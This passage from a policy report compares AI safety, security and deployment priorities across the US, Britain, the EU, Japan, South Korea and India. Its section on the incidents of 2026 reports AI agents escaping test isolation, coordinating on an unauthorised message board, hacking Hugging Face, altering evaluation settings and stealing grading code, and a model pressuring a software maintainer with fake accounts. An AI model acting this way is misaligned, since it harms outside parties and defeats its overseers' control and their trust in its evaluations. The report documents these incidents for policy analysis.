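By contrast, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission, with support from both parties. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, said its focus had been on security from the beginning. The founding papers partly support him, since weapons and cyberattacks were in the remit from 2023.

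Both institutes kept their tests for the most serious kinds of misuse. Britain dropped little of its other work. The United States narrowed what it counts as a risk and gave its centre a second job, promoting American AI abroad. This could conflict with the centre's first job because it gives the centre a reason not to publish bad news about American AI.

Later events damaged the American centre more than its new name did. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation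 and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will let politics shape the centre's findings. Others think closer ties to the president might bring it more money.

American testing continued. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new NIST programme that grades models with data their developers have not seen. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary scheme to test models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A month later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little way to judge how demanding the tests are.

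### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had been running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI's own account, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the work of others on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

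When American agents attacked Hugging Face, it used GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, to analyse the intrusion. CAISI is supposed to inspect this kind of model for backdoors. The British institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Both models are as easy for attackers to download as they are for defenders.

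The British institute also had an incident that month. In a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person.

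These events don't fit well into a policy built around hostile actors. Hugging Face suffered a security breach because OpenAI's agents did something their operators had not intended, which is a safety failure. No criminal or foreign state was involved. The breach fits the risk "from the models themselves" in Kyle's letter, but it doesn't fit any of the tasks on CAISI's list.

Meanwhile AI was exposing weaknesses in ordinary software much faster than before. By mid-November 2026 organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a security firm, credits most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of flaws, but because the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. Finding flaws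 improves security if someone repairs them, but repairs are slow. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic's public list had 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the people responsible for the software.

Governments responded in the autumn. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" in a voluntary pact. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out new protections, including changes to legislation and incident response (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Later in October, the government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, about two years of its budget, and £100 million for a laboratory to guard against biological threats (Hürriyet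 Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put this protection in the same package as help for British AI companies. The institute still has no regulatory powers, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

### Which causes have evidence behind them?

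Governments changed the names and remits in 2025, before the incidents of 2026, but the incidents do help explain the money and attention that followed. The Hürriyet Daily News connects the pressure on governments to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and the Associated Press places Trump's request after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. The timing is weaker evidence that the incidents prompted the American hacking tests, because the White House finalised the tests only weeks after the break-in and had probably been preparing them for longer. An attack on a software platform also wouldn't lead a government to build a biosecurity laboratory, and Britain had been worried about biological weapons since 2023.

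Kyle gave a different reason for the change in 2025. He said models had clearly become better over the previous 18 months at tasks that matter to national security. His letter gave no figures, but the institute was in a position to know, because its job was to test such models and it had existed for most of that period.

The best-documented cause is the work that security agencies were already doing. The 2023 paper argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because the tests depend on very sensitive knowledge. Few university researchers can check a model's advice on nerve agents against classified material, for example, though they can study biased outputs. Defence and intelligence agencies already had the staff and legal authority to do such checks, and both governments told their institutes to work with them. This would explain why tests for cyber and chemical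 or biological risks continued through every change of name and minister. The British institute has since moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates national security policy. The agencies' role doesn't explain why bias was dropped, though, since an institute can study both bias and security risks.

Politics probably explains the turn towards security. Bias and free speech divide parties, and Lutnick associated the old American approach with censorship, whereas almost nobody opposes work to prevent chemical weapons or child abuse images. Security work also required no new duties for AI companies, at a time when both governments wanted them to invest. A Labour government in Britain and a Republican one in the United States kept much the same tests, which suggests that these were the easiest part to defend. The evidence is circumstantial, because no minister gave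 political convenience as a reason. Vance's speech may have encouraged Britain to rename its institute, but the decision was probably already under way, because three days is a short time to plan a new team with the Home Office.

Developers' warnings mattered most at the beginning. They came before the Bletchley summit, and the companies that issued them took part. But developers kept warning in 2025, when governments were losing interest in safety, so warnings alone don't seem to be enough. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking for more money for the American centre, which still had $10 million a year in November. More recent appeals from company leaders to slow development have come alongside the incidents, so their effects are hard to separate.

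Public opinion is the least well-supported explanation for the turn to security. Kyle wrote that the new name matched "public expectations" of such an institute, but he cited no poll. By October 2026 most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) by the polling centre AP-NORC. That may well have pushed politicians to act, but people who want AI to slow down could just as easily want safety laws as more work on national security.

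## What does the United States put first?

The federal government puts American leadership in AI first and promotes security and deployment largely as ways to gain and keep that lead. It leaves safety mostly to AI companies, which have made voluntary promises, and to the states, some of which have passed laws.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Ford (2025) notes in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan presents dominance in AI as a foundation of national security. On that view, almost anything that helps American AI companies is a security measure, including faster building permits for data centres. The individual measures are therefore a better guide to the administration's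 priorities than the plan's broad appeal to security.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text, which has 30 headed sections under the three pillars. Ten deal mainly with security, such as protecting data centres from foreign spies and keeping chips from rivals. Four promote the use of American AI by businesses, civil servants, the armed forces and foreign customers. Only two are mainly about how AI systems behave, one covering research into understanding and controlling models and the other covering testing. Most of the remaining 14 would help Americans build more and better AI, through research funding, scientific data, electricity, chip factories, training and lighter regulation. Counting sections is a crude measure because they vary in length and cost, but safety comes a long way behind the rest.

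The adoption measures would fit in a Chinese plan. The administration argued that "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, had replaced a shortage of good models as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. It blamed distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, and called for a "try-first" culture across American industry.

One remedy is the regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. The plan proposes sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence" around the country, with the help of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. A start-up with software for reading X-rays, for example, might test it in hospitals. In return, participants would have to share their data and results openly.

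The plan also proposes programmes for particular sectors, including healthcare, energy and agriculture. NIST would bring companies and public bodies together to agree on standards for AI systems and to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. Every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model would get access to one, with training. The Defense Department would list its priorities for automation. Once the automated version of a task worked, the department would switch to it permanently as soon as practicable.

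These measures mostly remove obstacles or change how the government works. The plan sets no target for the share of businesses that should use AI. It only recommends measures to federal agencies, so including a measure doesn't prove that anyone carried it out. Military deployment has gone ahead, though. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the military's classified networks.

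The export programme applies the same thinking abroad. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose packages of everything a country needs to use AI: chips, models, software, applications and technical standards. Bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals. The administration said it worried that countries unable to buy American AI would come to depend on America's rivals. American officials took this offer to the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where they promoted "real AI sovereignty" and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A country that uses American chips and models in its hospitals may have more control than one that subscribes to a chatbot, but it still depends on an American supplier.

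### Which risks does the plan name?

The plan also warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It assigns CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, to test models for these abilities. Other risks it covers include backdoors in foreign models, faked evidence in court and workers losing their jobs to AI.

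One of the plan's strictest proposals would require any institution with federal research funding to buy made-to-order genetic material only from suppliers that screen both the order and the customer. The plan calls for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on assurances from suppliers or laboratories. The duty would fall on laboratories, and AI developers would face nothing comparable.

The plan also acknowledges that engineers often can't explain why a frontier model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. The plan justifies this research by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so it treats safety here as a condition for deployment. The research would also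 help address the risk of losing control of AI, but none of the plan's 30 sections discusses that risk.

The plan tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. Federal agencies would buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and CAISI would check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Both governments have made a model's politics an official concern, but China's rules on political content are much more restrictive because they apply to services for the public, while the American condition applies to what the government buys. An American company can still sell other customers a model that fails the condition.

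### Keeping chips from a rival

Export controls on chips are the clearest example of American security policy that does little for safety. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, under President Biden. Training a frontier model takes a great many of these chips, so a country that can't buy or make enough of them will find it harder to build the most capable systems, including military ones.

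The Action Plan would tighten the controls. Chips might report their location, so officials could tell whether a buyer in a permitted country had passed them on. Intelligence agencies would help look for smuggling routes. The existing rules covered the major chipmaking machines but left out many of their component systems, which the plan would also control. If allies sold China what American companies could not, Washington could respond with tariffs or a rule that extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

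The administration has not always chosen the strictest export controls. In December 2025 Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the American government. Denying China computing power was therefore not the administration's only aim. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, and the same argument appears in the plan as a reason to export to allies.

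No limit on chip sales to China would have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they came from an American company. Chip controls could make AI safer indirectly if they gave American developers a long enough lead to slow down and test their models properly. But chip controls can't ensure that developers would use the time for testing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after the incidents of summer 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (SpaceX's AI division). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

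The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. It mentions future "laws or regulations", so a stricter federal system remains possible.

The original text had no dates. The companies agreed some in December with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

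- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it has complied.

The accord's commitment to hire an auditor by a fixed date is more specific than most promises companies made at the Seoul summit. But it sets no date for the auditor to finish and no penalty for missing a deadline. Listed companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law requires them to and punishes false accounts. The accord has neither safeguard, so its value depends on whether the auditors see enough to find problems and whether anyone publishes what they find.

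The same day, Trump launched an AI-powered website for federal services and vowed not to "stifle" the technology, Basu reports. Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), though the two governments have since talked about AI again. The accord is consistent with Trump's vow because it asks companies to supervise themselves without asking them to slow down.

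### State laws

States have gone further than the federal government. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at the largest developers of frontier models. The table draws on the California statute, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). For Illinois, a dash means that a term is unconfirmed, not that the law lacks it.

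| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework | Broadly similar to the other two |
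| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | – |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | – |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it will assess and limit severe risks. The company decides what goes into it, so these laws don't set a safety standard the way a building code does. However, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, whereas a company that breaks the White House accord risks only embarrassment. California also protects employees who report dangers.

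The fines are small for the companies involved, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold and much less for the biggest ones. The duty to report incidents may matter more, because a regulator who learns of a near miss within three days can ask questions while the evidence is fresh. The Illinois audits start later than the accord's, but they are mandatory and annual.

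The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and to limit that funding if the rules would make it less effective. It also said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that don't unduly restrict innovation. Congress has been reluctant to go further. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

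In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by differing state laws. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state's statute. Illinois passed its law seven months later, New York has opened registration for the developers its law covers, and all three state laws still stand.

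### Suing under existing law

A government can also act against unsafe AI without writing new rules. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Courts have long accepted this kind of argument, holding companies responsible for harm they should have expected and could reasonably have prevented, whether from a faulty boiler or a badly guarded warehouse. On this reasoning, California has to show that a careful developer would have seen the danger and done more about it. The state can do that without proving that OpenAI wanted the attack or settling whether an AI agent can intend anything.

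Lawsuits usually come after the harm, which is a weakness in a safety policy. A court may also take years to decide what counted as an adequate safeguard in July 2026, and by then the models will be very different. But a large judgment can cost a company far more than a $1 million fine, and the risk of one gives every developer a reason to be careful.

Federal officials have also applied existing general laws to AI companies, despite the administration's dislike of AI regulation. The Action Plan told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to review earlier investigations that might burden AI innovation. Fifteen months later, the commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI and had subpoenaed both, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

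### Strategy, law, institutions and spending

US priorities differ across the four places where a government's emphasis shows. The national strategy puts leadership first, with security and adoption supporting it. Safety is prominent only in law, and most of that law comes from the states because Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models.

US institutions lean towards security. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, among its other members. An intelligence chief is well placed to judge what a hostile state might do with a stolen model, but less obviously qualified to judge why a model might deceive its developers. CAISI is responsible for that kind of technical work, but it has struggled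 to keep a director.

Spending suggests the same priority, though the figures are only roughly comparable. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, one-twentieth of the maximum value of a single contract. The contracts may run for several years and may not reach their maximum, so the gap in annual spending is smaller than these figures suggest.

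### The argument over American policy

The administration considers falling behind China the greatest danger. If China built the most capable systems, it could use them against the United States and sell them to countries that now buy American technology. Leading also helps with defense. The Action Plan argues that dangerous abilities will probably appear in American models before foreign adversaries have them, so testing American models gives the government early warning.

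Trump's advisers, including David Sacks, also favour rapid deployment with minimal regulation, and people who share their outlook argue that excessive caution does more harm than good (Fortune, 2025). A rule that delays a useful medical system by a year harms the patients it would have helped, even though nobody can identify them. Different rules in 50 states would also be expensive to follow, particularly for small companies. This is a weak objection to the three laws in the table, which place their main duties on very large developers.

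Some of the strongest criticism comes from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". Earlier that month, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training.

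Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since rules based on Anthropic's existing practices would burden its competitors more than Anthropic. Sacks, by contrast, took the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". But on the day the companies signed it, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, OpenAI's safety staff had already noticed the danger. An internal safety team and a hired auditor could give the same warnings under the accord, and OpenAI's executives would still be free to ignore them.

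## What do the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India put first?

All five put growth first in their strategies and their spending. The European Union puts safety first only in its law on the most capable models, which is much stricter than anything the other four have. Britain has no such law, but it has built a testing institute that Japan uses as a benchmark for its own. Japan, South Korea and India mainly want people and companies to use more AI, and their safety measures are voluntary or, in South Korea's case, largely on hold.

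### The EU's law on the most capable models

In the EU, a company that ignores its safety staff's warnings could be breaking the law. The EU has been phasing in its AI Act since August 2024. The Act regulates most AI according to how people use it, with stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models have separate rules, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk".

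The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because this is hard to judge in advance, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can contest the presumption by showing that their model doesn't present a systemic risk, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), and the European Commission can classify other models as presenting one.

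Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from developing the model
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the buildings and machines that house it from cyberattack

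The last duty is a security measure, and the other three are mainly about safety. Developers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, which most of the companies concerned have signed. Those that don't sign have to satisfy the Commission some other way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe €300 million, while California can fine it at most $1 million for a violation of the state's frontier AI law.

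The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has held technical talks with developers since 2025. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers, such as fines, for cases where talks aren't enough.

### The first test of those powers

The first case may involve OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic has said that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission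 has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Both happened during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise from development, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to do so.

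The answer may depend on whether the agents were running on a model already on sale in Europe. A company selling the model there would struggle to rely on the exclusion. If the model was unreleased, the company would have a better argument, and the Act would have a serious gap, because developers run their most capable models internally before releasing them.

The AI Office may also be understaffed. In a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no enforcement role, already had about 200 staff in 2025.

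### A delay for high-risk uses, and money for computing

The EU has become more lenient about everyday uses of AI. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The AI Act's protection for people rejected by hiring software is therefore delayed by 16 months.

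Industry had asked for a delay. Fuelle and Lang's *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (2025) mentions 44 European chief executives who wanted one, and wider complaints that companies couldn't prepare without clearer guidance. When the member states' governments approved the Omnibus, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* presented it as a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

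The Omnibus was a partial retreat. It did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission had already begun investigating X over such images in January under the Digital Services Act.

The EU has expanded its deployment policy at the same time. The Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 directs about €1 billion towards the use of AI in sectors such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing, and encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve. An older EU target is for 75 percent of companies to use AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030. A company that only stores its files in the cloud would count, so meeting the target would show little about AI use.

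The EU spends far more on building AI than on supervising it. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Private investors will pay part of that. Supervision costs much less than computing centres, so a small budget doesn't prove indifference, but the AI Office's staffing problem suggests that the Commission has treated enforcement as less urgent.

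### Britain

Britain has no general AI law. Regulators apply existing laws to AI in their own sectors, so the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banks. No regulator is specifically responsible for frontier models. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but in government it has relied on the companies' cooperation.

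Britain's main strategy is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan's 50 recommendations, and the government agreed to act on them. They include a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030 and "AI growth zones", where data centres get planning permission and electricity connections sooner. Public services would look for promising AI tools, pilot them and quickly expand the ones that work.

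The plan includes safety mostly as support for growth. Clifford recommended that the government keep funding what was then the AI Safety Institute, and that regulators report every year on how they had helped AI-driven innovation in their sectors. A regulator that has to publish its contribution to growth, but not the harms it prevented, will probably pay more attention to growth.

The government set aside about £2 billion for the plan in its June 2025 spending review, to be spent over several years. The AI Security Institute costs about £60 million a year, which is small compared with the plan but large for a testing body. The Japanese government has decided to expand its own testing body, and the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) names the British institute as the benchmark, with about 200 staff and an initial budget of around £100 million.

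British testers can find that a model is dangerous but can't stop its release, and they depend on developers for access. The European Commission can demand access and take a model off the market, but it may not have enough staff to find the danger. Britain's approach works as long as companies want the government's help, but a company that expects a bad result has good reason not to ask for it.

### Japan

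Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is mainly meant to get people to use AI. It contains no monetary penalties, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*.

Under Article 7 of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), in English translation, businesses that develop or use AI are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through "active utilization" of it. They must also cooperate with the government's AI measures. Under Article 8, citizens are asked to deepen their understanding of AI and interest in it. Many foreign readers would probably see a Chinese law with the same wording as typical of a government that puts deployment first.

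The Act does state that misuse of AI can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines, and Article 16 requires it to study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give guidance or advice. A company that ignores the advice cannot be fined under the Act, but it might be fined under another law, such as the personal data law.

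Japan's government sets out its AI priorities in a plan that it revises every year. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which the cabinet approved in July, has four pillars, with deployment first, followed by development, governance and preparing society for AI. The aim is for Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The state is supposed to lead by example, and 180,000 government employees already have access to its generative AI service, GENAI.

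The government's reasons are mostly domestic. Japan's population is shrinking and its regions are short of workers, so automating a clerk's or a carer's paperwork threatens fewer jobs than it would in a country with high unemployment. Japan also has an unusually large gap to close. Only about a quarter of people used generative AI in the 2024 financial year, according to Kyodo News' *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80%* (2025). The government acknowledges in its second plan that Japan fell further behind growing countries in 2025, in both AI use and private investment.

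Kyodo News took its figure from a draft of the first plan, which aimed to raise personal use of AI to 50 percent and eventually to 80 percent. Neither number appears in the English text of the first plan as the cabinet adopted it, or in that of the second plan. In the second plan, the government instead describes a society in which "almost all citizens" routinely use AI, and promises "appropriate benchmarks". Officials may have kept numerical targets in other documents, but leaving them out of the published plan makes it harder to say later that the government missed one.

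The treatment of risk changed more than the order of the pillars. The first plan, in December 2025, listed discrimination, disinformation and mistaken outputs among the main risks and called for the AI Safety Institute to double its staff immediately. Seven months later the government was much more worried about AI agents that find weaknesses in software and attack without human help. It now wants the institute to test frontier models for threats to national security, and it plans to use such models to find flaws in its own systems under a programme called Project YATA-Shield. Japan has moved towards security, as Britain and the United States did, but has kept "safety" in its institute's name.

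The second plan also commits the government to reviewing the AI Promotion Act as risks become more serious, so binding duties may still follow. For now, the government is putting its money into chips and AI. In late 2024 it promised more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) in support by the 2030 financial year.

### South Korea

South Korea comes closest to the EU on paper. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, describes the country as the second jurisdiction to adopt a comprehensive AI law. The Act combines support for the industry with three sets of duties, which Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, separates by type of system:

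- Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, and label what generative systems produce.
- Developers of frontier models must meet safety requirements.
- Companies that offer high-impact AI, in areas such as healthcare and nuclear safety, must manage its risks and keep people in charge of it.

South Korea and the EU both use a computing threshold in their rules for frontier models. Korea's is 10²⁶ calculations, ten times higher than the EU's, so it covers fewer models. The EU's high-risk rules depend instead on how people use AI. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* contrasts Korea's computing threshold for advanced models with the EU's approach based on use, but that contrast is accurate only for the high-risk rules.

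The penalties differ far more than the duties. In South Korea, a company that fails to label AI-generated content faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,400. Cooley (2026) lists two other offences that can lead to a fine: failing to appoint a representative in the country, and disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A large American developer could pay the maximum from a few minutes' revenue, so an order to change its product would matter more to it than the fine.

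The government has also granted a grace period of at least one year on fines, so they will start in late January 2027 at the earliest. According to the legal guide Chambers, officials will also hold off on investigations during this time, except in unusual circumstances. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes science ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government changed the name of the law's oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee.

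The analysis concludes that the government set out to neutralise its own law. But the grace period may simply have been meant to give companies time to prepare, as is common with new regulations. The EU gave developers of general-purpose models a year before its enforcement powers began. Start-ups had also complained that the law's language was vague, which would make it harder to obey, according to Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). Whether the ministry extends the grace period in 2027 will be better evidence of the government's intent.

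South Korea is much less hesitant about deployment and wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers. In September 2024 the previous government set targets of 70 percent AI adoption in industry and 95 percent in the public sector by 2030. The current president, Lee Jae-myung, proposed 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget, roughly three times as much as the year before.

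### India

India's government has considered a general AI law and decided against one for now. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) gives the reasoning in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), in which a committee concluded that existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many of AI's risks, and that regulators in each sector should govern how people use AI rather than the technology itself.

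The committee adopted seven principles. One, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal. Another covers safety, resilience and sustainability. The guidelines rank innovation above precaution more openly than most official documents do, but only as a tie-breaker, which would not apply if a system posed a clear danger.

In India, companies would adopt most safety measures voluntarily, and the government could make some of them compulsory as the industry matures. India would also develop its own method for assessing risk, based on evidence of actual harm. This approach makes sense for problems such as deepfakes and biased lending, where harm is already visible and foreign rules may not fit Indian conditions. It works less well for rare and severe risks, because the evidence would come only after the harm had happened. Criminal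 law can punish those responsible when an AI agent hacks a system, but it doesn't require the developer to test the agent beforehand.

India has an AI Safety Institute, which is supposed to do research, draft standards and test systems. In the foreword, the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, warns that weak safety measures could slow adoption. India thus treats safety as a way to support deployment, as Britain and Japan do in their plans.

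The IndiaAI Mission is India's main AI spending programme. EY's *AIdea report 2025* (2025) puts its funding at more than 10,000 crore rupees (100 billion rupees, or a little over $1 billion) across seven areas, including data, computing and responsible AI. Part of the money pays for 10,000 AI chips, so researchers and start-ups can use computing power they couldn't afford to buy. According to India's Press Information Bureau, IndiaAI and a related skills programme also support 500 doctoral students and 570 data laboratories.

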